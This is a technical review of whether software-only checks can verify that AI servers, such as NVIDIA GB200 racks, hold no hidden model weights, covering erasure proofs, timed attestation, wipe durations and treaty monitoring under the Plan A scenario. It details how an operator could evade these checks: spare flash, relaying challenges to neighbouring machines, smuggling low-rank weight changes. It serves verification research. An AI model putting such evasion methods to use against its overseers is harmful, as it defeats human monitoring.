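Some of the published weaknesses are faults of particular designs and can be fixed, for example by replacing an address generator that misses a third of memory or adding return addresses to a checksum. The MITRE experiment also suggests that timing can work on real equipment, at least against the attack its designers chose. But three problems recur across schemes, and a better checksum does not remove them. Designers cannot show that their routine is the fastest, malware often has somewhere unchecked to hide, and another machine may be able to supply the answer. The attacks therefore weaken the claim that a machine is clean more than the narrower claim that a particular piece of code ran unmodified.

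Kovah and colleagues compared timed attestation to the early days of cryptography, when designers relied on rules of thumb. They noted that the widely used AES cipher became a standard because it resisted known attacks, even though no one had proved it secure. That is a high standard for software attestation to meet, because cryptographers around the world spent about three years trying to break the candidates in the open competition that AES won.

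Few outsiders have tried to break the attestation schemes discussed here. Outside researchers ran attacks on the genuinity test, SWATT, the ICE-based schemes and Checkmate, although the attack on the genuinity test used the wrong processor. Li and colleagues analysed VIPER, and Kovah and colleagues independently tested Pioneer's approach by rebuilding it for Windows.

The evidence for the newer schemes is much weaker. SAGE and TrustCheckpoints were tested against attacks chosen by their own developers, and Gil-Pons and colleagues compared erasure protocols without including any device that tried to cheat.

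## Every place an AI server can hold data, and how long wiping takes

Erasure proofs and timed checksums can at best show that a certain amount of memory holds certain data. To conclude that a machine holds nothing else, the verifier has to do a subtraction:

room for hidden data = *C* − *F*

Here *C* is the machine's true capacity and *F* is the amount of data the verifier has confirmed. The challenges establish *F* but not *C*. If a GPU has 192 gigabytes of HBM but the verifier believes it has 186, a flawless proof for the 186 still leaves 6 gigabytes unchecked, enough to hold a model with six billion one-byte weights.

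Published schemes treat *C* as known. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification*, an informal research note, starts with a prover that has a single memory of known size, then adds a disk and an ordinary processor, because the prover could move data or work there. On a real server, *C* has to come from the manufacturer's specifications and physical inspection, and both have limits. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers governments that hide hardware inside servers in places where they expect even a trained inspector to miss it. In Cankaya's design, inspectors check that devices are correctly wired and installed but do not examine the silicon in depth. Cankaya calls proving that advanced chips are free of supply-chain attacks an unsolved challenge.

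### What a GB200 rack contains

NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays, each in effect a separate server with its own operating system, and nine switch trays that connect them. According to NVIDIA's guide to the DGX GB200 (2025), a compute tray has two Grace processors, four Blackwell GPUs, four 3.84-terabyte data drives, a 1.92-terabyte boot drive and six network cards. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Christmas Present* gives 512 gigabytes of host memory for each of the tray's two boards. The table lists the places where one tray can hold data, followed by the switches.

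| Place | Size | Can ordinary software address it? | Published software-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU registers | About 28 MB per GPU on the older A100 | Yes | SAGE's checksum fills them |
| GPU level-2 cache | 126 MB per GPU | Only indirectly | None aimed at it |
| HBM | About 744 GB visible | Yes | Erasure proofs, tried on an H200 |
| Host memory | 1,024 GB fitted, about 960 GB visible | Yes, with special privileges | Erasure proofs, tried on a Raspberry Pi and an H200 server |
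| Spare and error-correction cells | Perhaps 88 GB | No | None |
| Disks | 17.3 TB visible | Yes | Erasure proofs, tried on a Raspberry Pi's drive |
| Spare flash inside the disks | Perhaps 2.5 TB | No | None |
| Network cards | Varies | Only through the card's own firmware | VIPER, for a network card's firmware |
| Firmware chips | 16 bytes to 8 GB each on an older Dell server | Mostly no | VIPER's method, for peripherals |
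| Switches | Varies | Only through the switch's own software | None |

An operator can change some of these sizes easily. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9712*, a rack system built around the GB200's successor, has no slots for extra host memory, but each tray takes up to eight drives that staff can swap while it is running. Dell lists 1.1 petabytes of storage per rack, about three and a half times the total in NVIDIA's DGX GB200. An inspector has to check the capacity of each drive as well as the number of drives.

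Error-correction cells are much harder to check. Memory chips store extra bits that the hardware uses to repair errors, and they often include spare cells to replace faulty ones. SemiAnalysis gives 512 gigabytes for each GB200 board, while Dell's specification gives 480 gigabytes per Grace processor. The missing sixteenth is what one would expect if the system set memory aside for error correction, although neither source explains the difference. The HBM shows a similar gap. Nvidia's 13.4 terabytes for the rack is about 186 gigabytes per GPU, while freeCodeCamp gives 192 for the B200. If each pair of figures describes the same memory chips, about 88 gigabytes per tray are hidden from programs. That would be enough to hold a 70-billion-weight model, if an operator found a way to use it.

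The amount of working memory can also differ between two chips of the same model. NVIDIA describes a repair that programs fuses to permanently switch off faulty HBM channels, after which the GPU works normally. The repair changes the measurements in the chip's signed report, so some older drivers treated repaired GPUs as suspect. A verifier who distrusts the manufacturer has no independent way to tell a dead channel from a working one that software cannot reach.

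### Disks, firmware and switches

A flash drive has more storage than it advertises. Flash cells wear out and cannot be rewritten in place, so the drive's controller uses the spare space to write new data to fresh cells and clears the old ones later. Overwriting a file can therefore leave the old version in cells that the computer can no longer address. *Is the Data Really Gone?*, from the storage industry association SNIA, warns that physical copies can survive an ordinary erase and recommends the drive's built-in "Sanitize" command, which covers physical locations too. But the drive's firmware carries out that command, and an operator can replace the firmware. Some drives have also carried out erase commands incorrectly without anyone intending to cheat.

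A server also has many smaller memory chips. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, an earlier GPU server, lists dozens of memories, from 16 bytes for a password to two flash chips of 8 gigabytes each. One of the large chips holds software for the server's management controller, a small computer that can control the machine even when the main processor is off. The other saves a disk controller's cached data during a power cut, and the main processor cannot access it. Even the status light has a microcontroller with 8 kilobytes of storage. Most of these chips are closed to ordinary programs, but an operator can rewrite several of them with Dell's update tools. The two large chips alone could hold a model with 16 billion one-byte weights. The list is incomplete for an inspector because it leaves out parts that customers choose and has no entry for GPUs.

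A GPU's microcontrollers load some of their firmware from flash and the rest from the driver, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. A verifier who installs a clean driver replaces only the firmware that comes from the driver.

VIPER is the main published attempt to check peripheral firmware without a security chip. Adrian Perrig, one of SWATT's designers, and two colleagues published it in 2011. A program on the computer's main processor sends a challenge to the peripheral, which must compute a checksum of its firmware within a time limit. The researchers tested it on a Netgear network card in an ordinary PC and reported that it detected all the software-based attacks known at the time.

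VIPER's approach suits a PC whose owner fears an infected network card. In an inspection, the operator also controls the main processor, so the verifier would have to establish that processor's state before checking the peripherals. The verifier would also need a checksum routine for each type of controller, tuned to run as fast as that controller allows. A GB200 tray has two types of network card and two management controllers, and nobody has published such a routine for any of them.

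The switches are computers too, and each switch tray contains a server-grade processor, according to NVIDIA's device attestation documentation. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how security chips in the tray sign measurements of the firmware, including both flash units in each protected component. The signing keys stay in the hardware and their certificates lead back to NVIDIA, so this is the kind of evidence that software-only checks are meant to avoid. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, which connect racks to one another, have their own disks. NVIDIA provides a command that wipes these disks by deleting their encryption keys and erasing the data, but the verifier has to trust the switch's software to carry it out. samdorey lists wiping the memory of network switches as an open question.

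### Getting at the memory

Amodo Design's experiments, which samdorey reported in 2026, are the main published attempt to run an erasure proof on AI hardware. They began with a practical problem that the theory ignores. Ordinary programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones, and the operating system can move a program's data to disk when memory runs short. A wiping program that appears to fill all the memory might therefore have some of its data moved to disk, leaving part of the physical memory untouched.

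Linux has a special file that gives direct access to physical memory, but most versions disable it because malware can abuse it. Even with the file enabled, Linux paused the wiping program, moved its data to disk or shut it down to reclaim memory. Building the program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, solved this because it could then stop Linux from doing these things. However, a mistake there can make the operating system run out of memory and crash.

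The team first tried this on a Raspberry Pi 5. They stripped Linux down as far as they could, removing even the display drivers, and loaded it over the network. The program wiped nearly all of the Pi's memory and all the visible space on an attached drive. This showed that an erasure proof can run on a complete, if small, computer. But the Pi's processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory, and there is no separate GPU driver to keep in memory during the wipe.

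### The hash functions and the time limit

The next tests used a server with a 32-core AMD processor and an Nvidia H200. The fill came from a graph of hashes, so hashing speed determines both how long the wipe takes and how much a cheater can recompute. The team compared several functions on short inputs and found BLAKE3 best for the GPU. On the AMD processor, Dual-AES-PRF, which uses the processor's built-in encryption instructions, was faster, at 40.9 million hashes a second.

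samdorey argues that the function need not be a cryptographic hash, as long as nobody can obtain an output without doing the calculation. This is the weakest step in the argument for security. Dual-AES-PRF comes from a family of functions that look random to someone who does not know the key, but the prover must have the key to compute the fill. Cryptographers do sometimes treat AES with a public key as a random function, but doing so needs its own justification, which samdorey does not give.

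A cheater can compute 40,900 hashes within the 1-millisecond time limit, so the team designed the host-memory graphs to require at least 65,536 hashes for any missing label, which takes 1.6 milliseconds at the measured speed. Fetching a stored label takes a tiny fraction of the limit, so most of the limit is an allowance for network delay. samdorey considers 1 millisecond a safe overestimate because switches in advanced data centres add only microseconds.

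The team used 32,768 for the GPU's memory. That is enough only if no processor within reach can compute a chain of BLAKE3 hashes faster than one hash every 30 nanoseconds. BLAKE3 helps here because it is comparatively slow on the main processor for short inputs.

### Why smaller chunks are faster

Covering 130 GiB of memory with a single graph takes about 9.1 trillion hashes, or about 61 hours at 40.9 million a second.

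The team therefore divided the memory into 2 MiB chunks and gave each its own graph. The smaller graphs need only about 550 hashes per kept label, which reduces the 61 hours to about 16. Because the graphs are independent, processor cores can work on different chunks without waiting for one another, and 32 threads running at full speed would reduce the 16 hours to about half an hour. Each thread also needs less working space, so the program can wipe a little more of the memory.

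Chunks cannot shrink indefinitely, because each graph must be deep enough that recomputing labels takes longer than the time limit. A shorter limit would allow smaller graphs but reduce the work only modestly. With a limit of 0.1 milliseconds, a graph of 8,192 labels would be enough, but the work would still be about 370 hashes per label.

These figures correct those in samdorey's original post, which left out part of the requirement that the fill contain only labels that are hard to recompute. That omission makes a secure wipe look faster than it can be, because a cheater could discard the easy labels and rebuild them on demand.

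### From 43 minutes to 24 hours

From the test results, samdorey estimates that wiping everything except the disks on a GB200 compute tray would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. Nobody has published a measurement on a GB200, but a rough calculation gives a similar time. Filling 960 gigabytes of host memory takes about 16.5 trillion hashes, and a tray has 144 Grace cores. If each core matched the per-core speed measured on the AMD processor, the job would take about 47 minutes, with the GPUs filling their own memory at the same time. But the Grace cores have a different design, so their hashing speed may differ.

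The GB200 also differs from the test server in how its processors share memory. NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) 1.0* explains that the GB200's CPU and GPU can each address the other's memory directly, unlike in systems that connect them over the usual PCIe link. This makes it easier to move hidden data between the two memories during a wipe. If the verifier wiped one part after another, an operator could keep the data ahead of the wipe. The verifier must therefore have all the memory filled before issuing any challenges, and then challenge the different kinds of memory in an unpredictable order.

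Even a 43-minute wipe is too slow for some proposals. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* includes wipes every few minutes among its more aggressive measures. A server that took 43 minutes per wipe could not keep to that schedule, and trying to would leave it no time for other work.

The disks take far longer. The team filled a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped sharply, to between 70 and 180 MiB a second. Many drives keep a small area for fast writing and slow down once it is full. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB a second. At that speed, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. The 15 terabytes matches the four data drives in one tray, without the boot drive. Since the trays could work in parallel, a whole rack need not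 take longer.

The estimate probably overstates the time needed to wipe the drives, because it assumes that the tray writes to one drive at a time, at the speed of an ordinary drive. Writing to all of them at once would cut the time to about six and a half hours, and samdorey plans to investigate this. Faster drives would help more. Tom's Hardware's *The NVMe Destroyinator can wipe 16 NVMe drives simultaneously* reports a manufacturer's figure of 64 gigabytes a second across 16 drives. At 4 gigabytes a second each, a 3.84-terabyte drive would take 16 minutes, although a machine built for erasing drives does not have to generate a fill that a verifier can check.

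With faster disks, generating that fill might become the slowest step. At 550 hashes per label, 17.3 terabytes need about 300 trillion hashes, which would take all 144 cores about 14 hours at the measured speed. samdorey suggests using the GPUs if hashing is the bottleneck, but no one has tried this yet.

### What stays unwiped

On a GPU server, the residue also includes the GPU drivers. samdorey hopes to keep the total below 1 GiB by building a minimal version of Linux, but fitting the drivers into it still needs work. The Raspberry Pi's residue was about 0.1 GiB without GPU drivers.

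1 GiB holds 1.07 billion weights at 8 bits each, or twice as many at 4 bits. A model of that size is far smaller than the most capable ones. If every tray in a rack had its own 1 GiB, the rack would have 18 GiB, enough for about 19 billion 8-bit weights, though the approved software would take up much of the space.

Changes to a model are a bigger concern. A common method, low-rank adaptation, stores a change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million entries, but a rank-16 change to it needs only two tables of 8,192 by 16, or 262,144 numbers in all. Changing four such tables in each of a model's 80 layers takes about 84 million numbers, or 168 megabytes at two bytes each. An operator could keep several of these changes within 1 GiB and apply them to the approved model after the inspection. A residue of 1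 GiB therefore rules out a large hidden model but not a hidden change to the approved one.

The residue must also include any storage the wiping program cannot address, including spare flash, which is far larger than 1 GiB. A tentative reading of samdorey's figures leaves about 110 terabytes unwiped in a full rack. NVIDIA's parts list suggests less. If a 3.84-terabyte drive contains 4 tebibytes of flash, as is common, it has about 0.56 terabytes to spare. With the boot drive, that makes about 2.5 terabytes per tray and 45 terabytes per rack. Reaching 110 terabytes would require either drives that hold back more than a third of their visible capacity, which is high but possible, or a rack with more storage. samdorey's figure for a rack is 500 terabytes, well above the roughly 340 in NVIDIA's configuration.

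The lower estimate is still enough space for more than 600 copies of a 70-gigabyte model. Using that space would require altered drive firmware, which is hard to engineer but well within a government's means. An erasure proof that covers only the addresses a drive exposes would not detect data hidden there.

Taking the drives out of the trays would remove both the spare flash and the longest part of the wipe, and samdorey asks what a data centre built that way would look like. NVIDIA's guide describes the data drives as a cache, with the main copy in shared network storage. A tray without drives could still load a model from that storage, so the verifier would also have to control what reaches the tray over the network.

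## Help from another machine: isolation and response times

Suppose an operator owns two servers, each with an H200, and the verifier inspects only one. The verifier sends that server 141 gigabytes of random data. The server forwards the data to its neighbour and keeps a hidden model in its own memory. Whenever the verifier asks for a block, the server fetches it from the neighbour and passes it on. It answers every challenge correctly without erasing anything. The counting argument still holds, but the prover has 282 gigabytes of memory while the verifier believes it has 141.

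Timed checksums also fail when another device stores data or computes answers for the one being checked. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011) note in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* that software attestation is secure only if the device cannot collude with a more powerful one. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proves that no erasure protocol in its formal model is secure unless something keeps the attacker at a distance. So a verifier cannot solve the problem by choosing better challenges.

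The operator can also use the neighbour only for storage, copying the hidden model to it before the verifier wipes the inspected server and copying it back the next day. The erasure proof is then genuine, and no time limit on the answers would reveal the copy, because the inspected server computes them itself.

Both tricks were hard to carry out with sensors. Perito and Tsudik's sensor took about a minute to receive 644 kilobytes by radio, and a verifier could jam the radio. A 400-gigabit link, ordinary in an AI data centre, is more than four million times faster and would move a 70-gigabyte model in about 1.4 seconds. AI companies buy such links because large models run across many chips that must constantly exchange data.

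Published proposals deal with outside help in three ways. The verifier can disconnect the machine, wipe every connected device at the same time, or set time limits so short that a remote answer arrives late.

### Disconnecting the machine

Bursuc and colleagues call full isolation cumbersome even for small devices, because the verifier has to close every communication channel, for example by jamming or with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). In a data centre most of the channels are cables, which inspectors can see and unplug. But a single GB200 tray has six network cards as well as its links to the rack's switches, and it needs these connections to do its normal work.

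Cankaya therefore draws the boundary around a group of servers. For running finished models, the group could be a pod of a few hundred accelerators, with monitored links as the only way in or out. Traffic inside the pod stays unmonitored because the links there carry far more data and are harder to tap. Training might need a boundary around the entire cluster.

The boundary does not have to be perfect. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep covert signals, such as radio emissions or fluctuations on power lines, below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a 70-gigabyte model would take nearly 18 years. Relaying one challenge and its 256-bit answer would take about 0.3 seconds, far longer than any time limit proposed for these checks. But a 168-megabyte change to a model's weights would get out in about 16 days, so a leak at this rate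 matters if the operator has weeks to prepare.

### Wiping every connected device at once

Disconnecting a pod does not stop machines inside it from helping each other. The verifier therefore has to fill everything in the pod before issuing any challenges, as it would with a single machine. samdorey applies this constraint to the entire system because an operator could otherwise move data between trays whose traffic the verifier cannot observe.

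A hidden model is harder to catch in a pod than in one machine. Ten challenges are enough to catch a hidden 70-gigabyte model on a single H200. A pod of 288 GPUs in four GB200 racks has about 123 terabytes of visible HBM and host memory, so the same model displaces only 0.057% of the fill. A thousand challenges spread over the pod would catch it only 43% of the time, and reaching 99.9% would take about 12,000. If the machines generated the fill from a seed, the verifier would need about three hours to compute that many answers at samdorey's measured hashing rate. It could spread this work over several processors or, as samdorey suggests, do it before or during the wipe.

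At 1 GiB per tray, the pod's 72 trays would leave a total of 77 gigabytes unwiped. An operator could split a hidden model across whatever part of that the wiping software did not occupy.

The verifier must also switch between trays unpredictably as it issues challenges. If it finished with one tray before starting on the next, the operator could move the hidden model from the untested tray to the tested one in a second or two. SAGE addresses the same problem for checksums, rather than erasure, by checking the fastest GPU first and keeping it under control.

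A device that finishes early has to keep its fill and stay idle until the slowest device is ready, so slow disks delay the whole pod.

### Allowing a helper, provided it is slow

Bursuc and colleagues proved that full isolation is unnecessary if communication with the helper is slow enough. They keep the usual fill and random challenges, but the verifier also times each answer separately and accepts only if every answer is correct and arrives within a time limit, Δ.

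The helper in their model has unlimited memory and computing power, and it can communicate with the device while the memory is being filled and between challenges. Before each challenge, it can replace everything the device has stored, using its knowledge of all earlier challenges. Its only restriction is that it cannot act between a challenge and the corresponding answer.

That one restriction is enough because any help during a challenge arrives too late, so a device that can store only *M* bits must answer from those bits. Rearranging the memory between challenges gains nothing, so the helper's best strategy is to choose the most useful contents and leave them there. The problem then reduces to that of a device without help, and the bounds for random and generated fills apply.

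Besides the usual conditions for an erasure proof, such as a known memory size, the theorem needs two more:

- No helper's answer can arrive within Δ.
- The verifier knows which device is answering. The protocol exchanges no identities, so the verifier must establish this some other way, such as by looking at the device.
Very short rounds are essential. A checksum that runs for half a second gives a helper a few microseconds away plenty of time to contribute, whereas a single memory lookup gives it almost none. For the same reason, Bursuc and colleagues could not adapt Karvelas and Kiayias's erasure protocol, in which the device computes labels only after the challenge arrives.

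They also found a flaw in an earlier protocol with timed rounds. The device's memory held a large table of states, and each challenge moved the device from one state to another. After a few moves, some states could no longer occur, so a cheater could discard them and reuse the space. The original proof did not account for this because its model had no measure of how much memory a cheater used.

*Distance bounding*, which times an exchange to limit distance, is in use elsewhere. One protection against relay attacks on contactless payments times the exchange of 32-bit messages. Erasure proofs need longer messages, 256 bits in Bursuc and colleagues' example. They estimated from other researchers' Bluetooth experiments that 128 rounds would take about 10 seconds, but did not test the timed phase themselves. Their theorem therefore shows what follows if a helper is too slow, but not whether a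 verifier can enforce that on real equipment.

### Microseconds against a millisecond

Cankaya estimates what enforcing it would involve in a data centre. Reading a block from a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds using remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA lets one machine read another's memory without involving its processor. The timing of the network card between the server and the verifier's probe varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the extra delay from a remote fetch would be about ten times as large as this variation.

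This estimate assumes that the probe sits directly at the server's network port and that the server's software handles messages without going through the ordinary operating system. Each switch between the probe and the server would add delay and variation.

The 1-millisecond limit in Amodo Design's experiments is 500 to 1,000 times longer than a remote fetch. Overestimating the round trip is the cautious choice against a cheater who recomputes discarded labels, because it leads to deeper graphs, but it makes fetching easier, because a longer limit allows helpers to be further away. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so in principle the helper could be in another city. A 1-millisecond limit therefore does not prevent the prover from retrieving the data from another device, although samdorey's post describes the time limit as doing so. The security of that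 wipe depends on the simultaneous wiping or on disconnection.

A much shorter limit would work for memory but not for disks. Cankaya cites an Intel drive, advertised as the world's fastest for data centres, that takes 3 microseconds on average to read a small block. Another server's memory can deliver the same block in 1 to 2 microseconds, so any limit the drive can meet would also let that server help. An operator hiding 70 gigabytes on a disk would need only 70 gigabytes of memory elsewhere to hold the data the disk should contain.

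Another difficulty is that honest devices sometimes answer late. In measurements Cankaya cites, 99.9% of the network card's timing variation falls within 80 nanoseconds, which leaves about one answer in a thousand outside that range. Bursuc and colleagues' protocol rejects a device for a single late answer. If the verifier allows some late answers, a cheater can use them to fetch missing data from elsewhere. With 1,000 challenges to an H200 and no late answers allowed, a missing 1 GiB escapes detection about once in 2,000 attempts. If the verifier accepted up to five late answers, it would escape more than a fifth of the time.

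Cankaya writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has demonstrated using timing over any network to tell one server's memory from another's. Most published checks that rely on precise timing put the clock very close to the memory. SAGE used an enclave in the same server, and TrustCheckpoints used an attached microcontroller. In a scheme for phones, the SIM card was preferred because timing over the network varied too much.

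Even a successful probe might not single out one server. Cankaya describes a *response-time domain* as a set of memories whose delays differ by less than the probe can measure. He expects that one probe could cover all the GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. In a GB200 rack, that is 72 GPUs. Timing would then rule out helpers outside the rack, but the verifier would still have to wipe everything inside it at the same time.

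### Testing where a GPU keeps its data

Monfared and colleagues came closest to testing this on AI hardware. They asked whether a verifier could tell from response times alone that a block of data was in a GPU's own memory rather than the server's host memory.

They placed 60 gigabytes of random data on an Nvidia H100. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, the verifier sent fresh random numbers. The GPU had to combine these with the stored data in many parallel runs of Argon2id, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory access, and return a short digest. The extra time when the data is elsewhere is roughly

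Δ*T* ≈ *S* / *B*

where *S* is the amount of data that has to cross the link to the GPU and *B* is the speed of the link. This test therefore depends on how much data a link can carry per second, whereas Cankaya's estimate depends on how long one small request takes.

In 550 tests, responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was in the GPU's memory. The two sets of times were easy to tell apart, and they remained distinguishable when the GPU had accessed the data shortly before the timed run. Monfared and colleagues also ran language models on the GPU during the test. The largest, with 72 billion weights, did not fit beside the 60 gigabytes of test data and pushed part of that data into host memory, which noticeably delayed the responses. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the models that did fit.

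The test cannot rule out those smaller models. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 60 gigabytes of test data leave 20 gigabytes unchecked, enough for a model with up to 20 billion one-byte weights. A cheater could also move less of the data to shorten the delay. By the formula, moving 6 gigabytes instead of 60 would cause about a tenth of the delay, and a faster link between the GPU and host memory would shorten it further.

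Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds for rejecting an answer or measure how often the test would flag an honest operator or miss a cheating one. They describe their results as statistical indicators of use, not cryptographic proof. Three other tests in the same study, some on an older Nvidia T4 and some on the H100, measured how busy a GPU was by timing how fast it solved puzzles. The GPU solved them more slowly when a language model was running, but the tests did not check what its memory held.

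The most serious limit for an inspector is that the test can't rule out help from an identical GPU. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint, based on the small rounding errors that each type of GPU makes, to stop an operator from sending the work to different hardware. The fingerprint identifies the model of GPU but not the individual chip, and their threat model allows outsourcing to another GPU of the same model. An operator with a second H100 could keep the test data there and have it compute the whole answer. Forwarding the challenge would add microseconds, while the test is designed to detect a difference of hundreds of milliseconds.

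Sadeghi and colleagues proposed tying an answer to one chip by adding a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, and mixing its output into every step of the checksum. A helper would need a new output from the chip at each step, and the design relies on the chip's external links being too slow to supply them. This is more plausible for a sensor than for an accelerator built to exchange data with its neighbours at high speed. The verifier must also be able to predict the circuit's outputs, using either a secret model made by a trusted manufacturer or a list recorded in a secure place before the chip enters service.

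## What a successful check is worth afterwards

Even a sound check applies only while it is running. Suppose the verifier knows the machine's true capacity, has filled nearly all of it and has ruled out outside help, and the server passes. The operator can then reconnect the server to the network and reload a hidden model within seconds. An inspector wants to know about the weeks that follow, which the check doesn't cover.

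### Changes between checks

The MITRE team's malware hid while the checksum ran and returned afterwards. The same kind of cheat can also operate for weeks between checks. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) illustrates this with sensors that measure a city's electricity use. A cheater installs software that reports false readings, then restores the approved software just before the scheduled check. Unpredictable checks do not solve this, because malware can watch the channel that carries the request and erase itself when a request arrives.

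A device could measure itself at short intervals and store the results, but De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon found that this takes so much of a small processor's time that its real work may suffer. Their design, RATA, adds a small circuit that logs the time of the latest write to program memory. Ordinary software cannot alter the log, and the device's signed answer to a challenge covers it. The verifier learns what the program memory contains and how long it has been unchanged. Checks are also faster, because the device usually doesn't have to read its whole memory each time.

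RATA detects changes but does not prevent them. It needs a secret key and extra hardware, so it is not software-only, and it targets microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. The idea would be hard to transfer to an accelerator. Any write to a sensor's program is suspicious because the program rarely changes, but a GPU writes to its HBM constantly as it works. The log would always show a recent change unless the circuit could distinguish the memory that holds the model from the memory that holds work in progress.

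Without such a log, a verifier can repeat the wipe often, control what enters the machine between wipes, or do both.

### Wipes as one measure among several

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, recommends that the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. In the scenario, the two countries reach this agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan would move AI chips to licensed, inspected sites, and estimates that preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years.

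Plan A would let data centres keep running finished models while making it very hard to train new ones. Training across many racks involves far more communication than running a model, so the plan would remove the fast network that connects racks. Network taps would copy the remaining traffic, and a separate server would re-run a sample of the work to check that an approved model produced the recorded outputs. Wipes would periodically clear each rack's memory, and the operator could then reload only approved software and weights.

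Cankaya's design relies mainly on the taps:

1. Taps compute hashes of all traffic that crosses the boundary of a group of servers. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
3. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, re-run the work and compare results.
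4. A short verdict leaves the isolated area only if all of them agree.

The operator cannot change its account of the traffic later, because altered traffic would no longer match the hashes. Guards, cameras and inspections protect the taps and cables. A tap could still miss signals hidden in the timing of the traffic, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) adds a gateway device that removes them. Cankaya treats challenges to memory as an optional second source of evidence, partly because they need equipment much closer to the memory than a tap is.

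### Does it matter what is in memory?

Critics of Plan A have asked why a rack's memory matters if the verifier checks everything that comes out of it. They argue that a hidden model is useless to the operator if it can never send its results anywhere, so the taps and the re-run work are already enough, and wiping only takes servers out of service.

The plan's supporters reply that wipes guard against leaks in the other measures. Random sampling can miss some false records. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 checks that find nothing give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false. An operator can also hide information in traffic that looks legitimate, and according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, it is unclear whether re-running outputs can reduce such covert channels below 1% of traffic. If a rack may send 10 megabytes a second, 1% of that is 8.6 gigabytes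 a day, or over 8 billion characters of plain text. A hidden model could deliver a great deal of work in that much text.

The objection holds for a perfect system, but nobody has built one. Wipes are also more useful when combined with limits on communication, because a wipe forces the operator to reload the hidden model, which takes time over a slow link. Over an unrestricted link, the operator could reload it in seconds, and the wipe would achieve almost nothing.

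Wipes also hinder training that uses little communication, in which each rack trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges a compressed summary of what it has learned. One project trained a model with 72 billion weights this way, compressing its updates 146-fold and exchanging them every 30 steps. For a model with a trillion weights, the same method would send about 27 gigabytes per exchange, which takes 46 minutes at 10 megabytes a second. If each step takes 10 seconds, the 30 steps between exchanges take 5 minutes, so training would run roughly ten times slower.

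Slowing monitored chips tenfold may not be enough. Plan A's developers think monitoring might leave as little as 0.1% of the world's computing power uncovered, and a thousandfold slowdown would bring the monitored chips down to about that level. The tenfold figure is also uncertain, because the 72-billion-weight project used only 20 copies of the model and a large data centre would need thousands. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, call their analysis of communication limits a starting point for future work.

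Each exchange is small, but the changes add up until almost every weight in the rack's copy differs from the approved model. A wipe destroys that accumulated change, and the operator can reload only the approved weights. To continue training, the rack would have to receive the whole change again.

### How often to wipe

At 8 bits per weight, a complete update to a trillion-weight model is a trillion bytes. At 10 megabytes a second, sending it takes

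10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds

or nearly 28 hours. Wipes therefore have to come more often than about once a day. If they came every 12 hours, a rack could receive at most 43% of the update before losing it again.

Smaller amounts of data take less time to smuggle back in. The table assumes that the operator uses the rack's whole allowance for smuggling. The last column gives the share of time spent wiping if each wipe takes 43 minutes and the pause between wipes is just long enough for the data to arrive.

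| What the operator wants back | Size | Time to arrive | Share of time spent wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete update to a trillion weights | 1 TB | 27.8 hours | 2.5% |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 70 GB | 1.9 hours | 27% |
| Complete update, compressed sixteenfold | 62.5 GB | 1.7 hours | 29% |
| Low-rank change to a model | 168 MB | 17 seconds | 99% |

The compressed row is plausible because researchers have compressed model weights sixteenfold with little loss of ability after some further training. It is less certain whether updates compress as well. A low-rank change is so small that no practical schedule of wipes would keep it out.

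samdorey's 43-minute estimate is for a tray without its disks. With disks, the estimate is over 24 hours, so a rack wiped daily would have no time for other work. samdorey plans to investigate wiping only part of a system each time. That would be faster, but the verifier would have to stop the operator from moving hidden data into the parts not being wiped.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also rates wipes "maybe impractical" because reliably clearing saved copies of a model means erasing more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. A GB200 rack has about 31 terabytes of visible HBM and host memory, so less than about 3 gigabytes could remain. Leaving 1 GiB in each of 18 trays would leave 19 gigabytes, about six times the limit. The spare flash in the disks would exceed it by a much larger factor. According to the same post, governments could probably securely remove fast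 connections or limit bandwidth with a year's preparation.

Plan A's supporters suggest keeping disks out of the racks. The racks would then reload the approved model from a separate store after each wipe. That store needs its own fast link, because at 10 megabytes a second a trillion-weight model would take as long to reload as the forbidden update. The verifier would have to make sure that only approved weights could travel over that link.

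One quicker method proposed for clearing what is left is to cut the power to the rack, since HBM and host memory lose their contents without it. The verifier would have to control the power supply and keep the memory off long enough, because data can survive a brief interruption. Cutting the power also does not prove that the memory was empty at any moment after the restart, and it does not erase the firmware chips.

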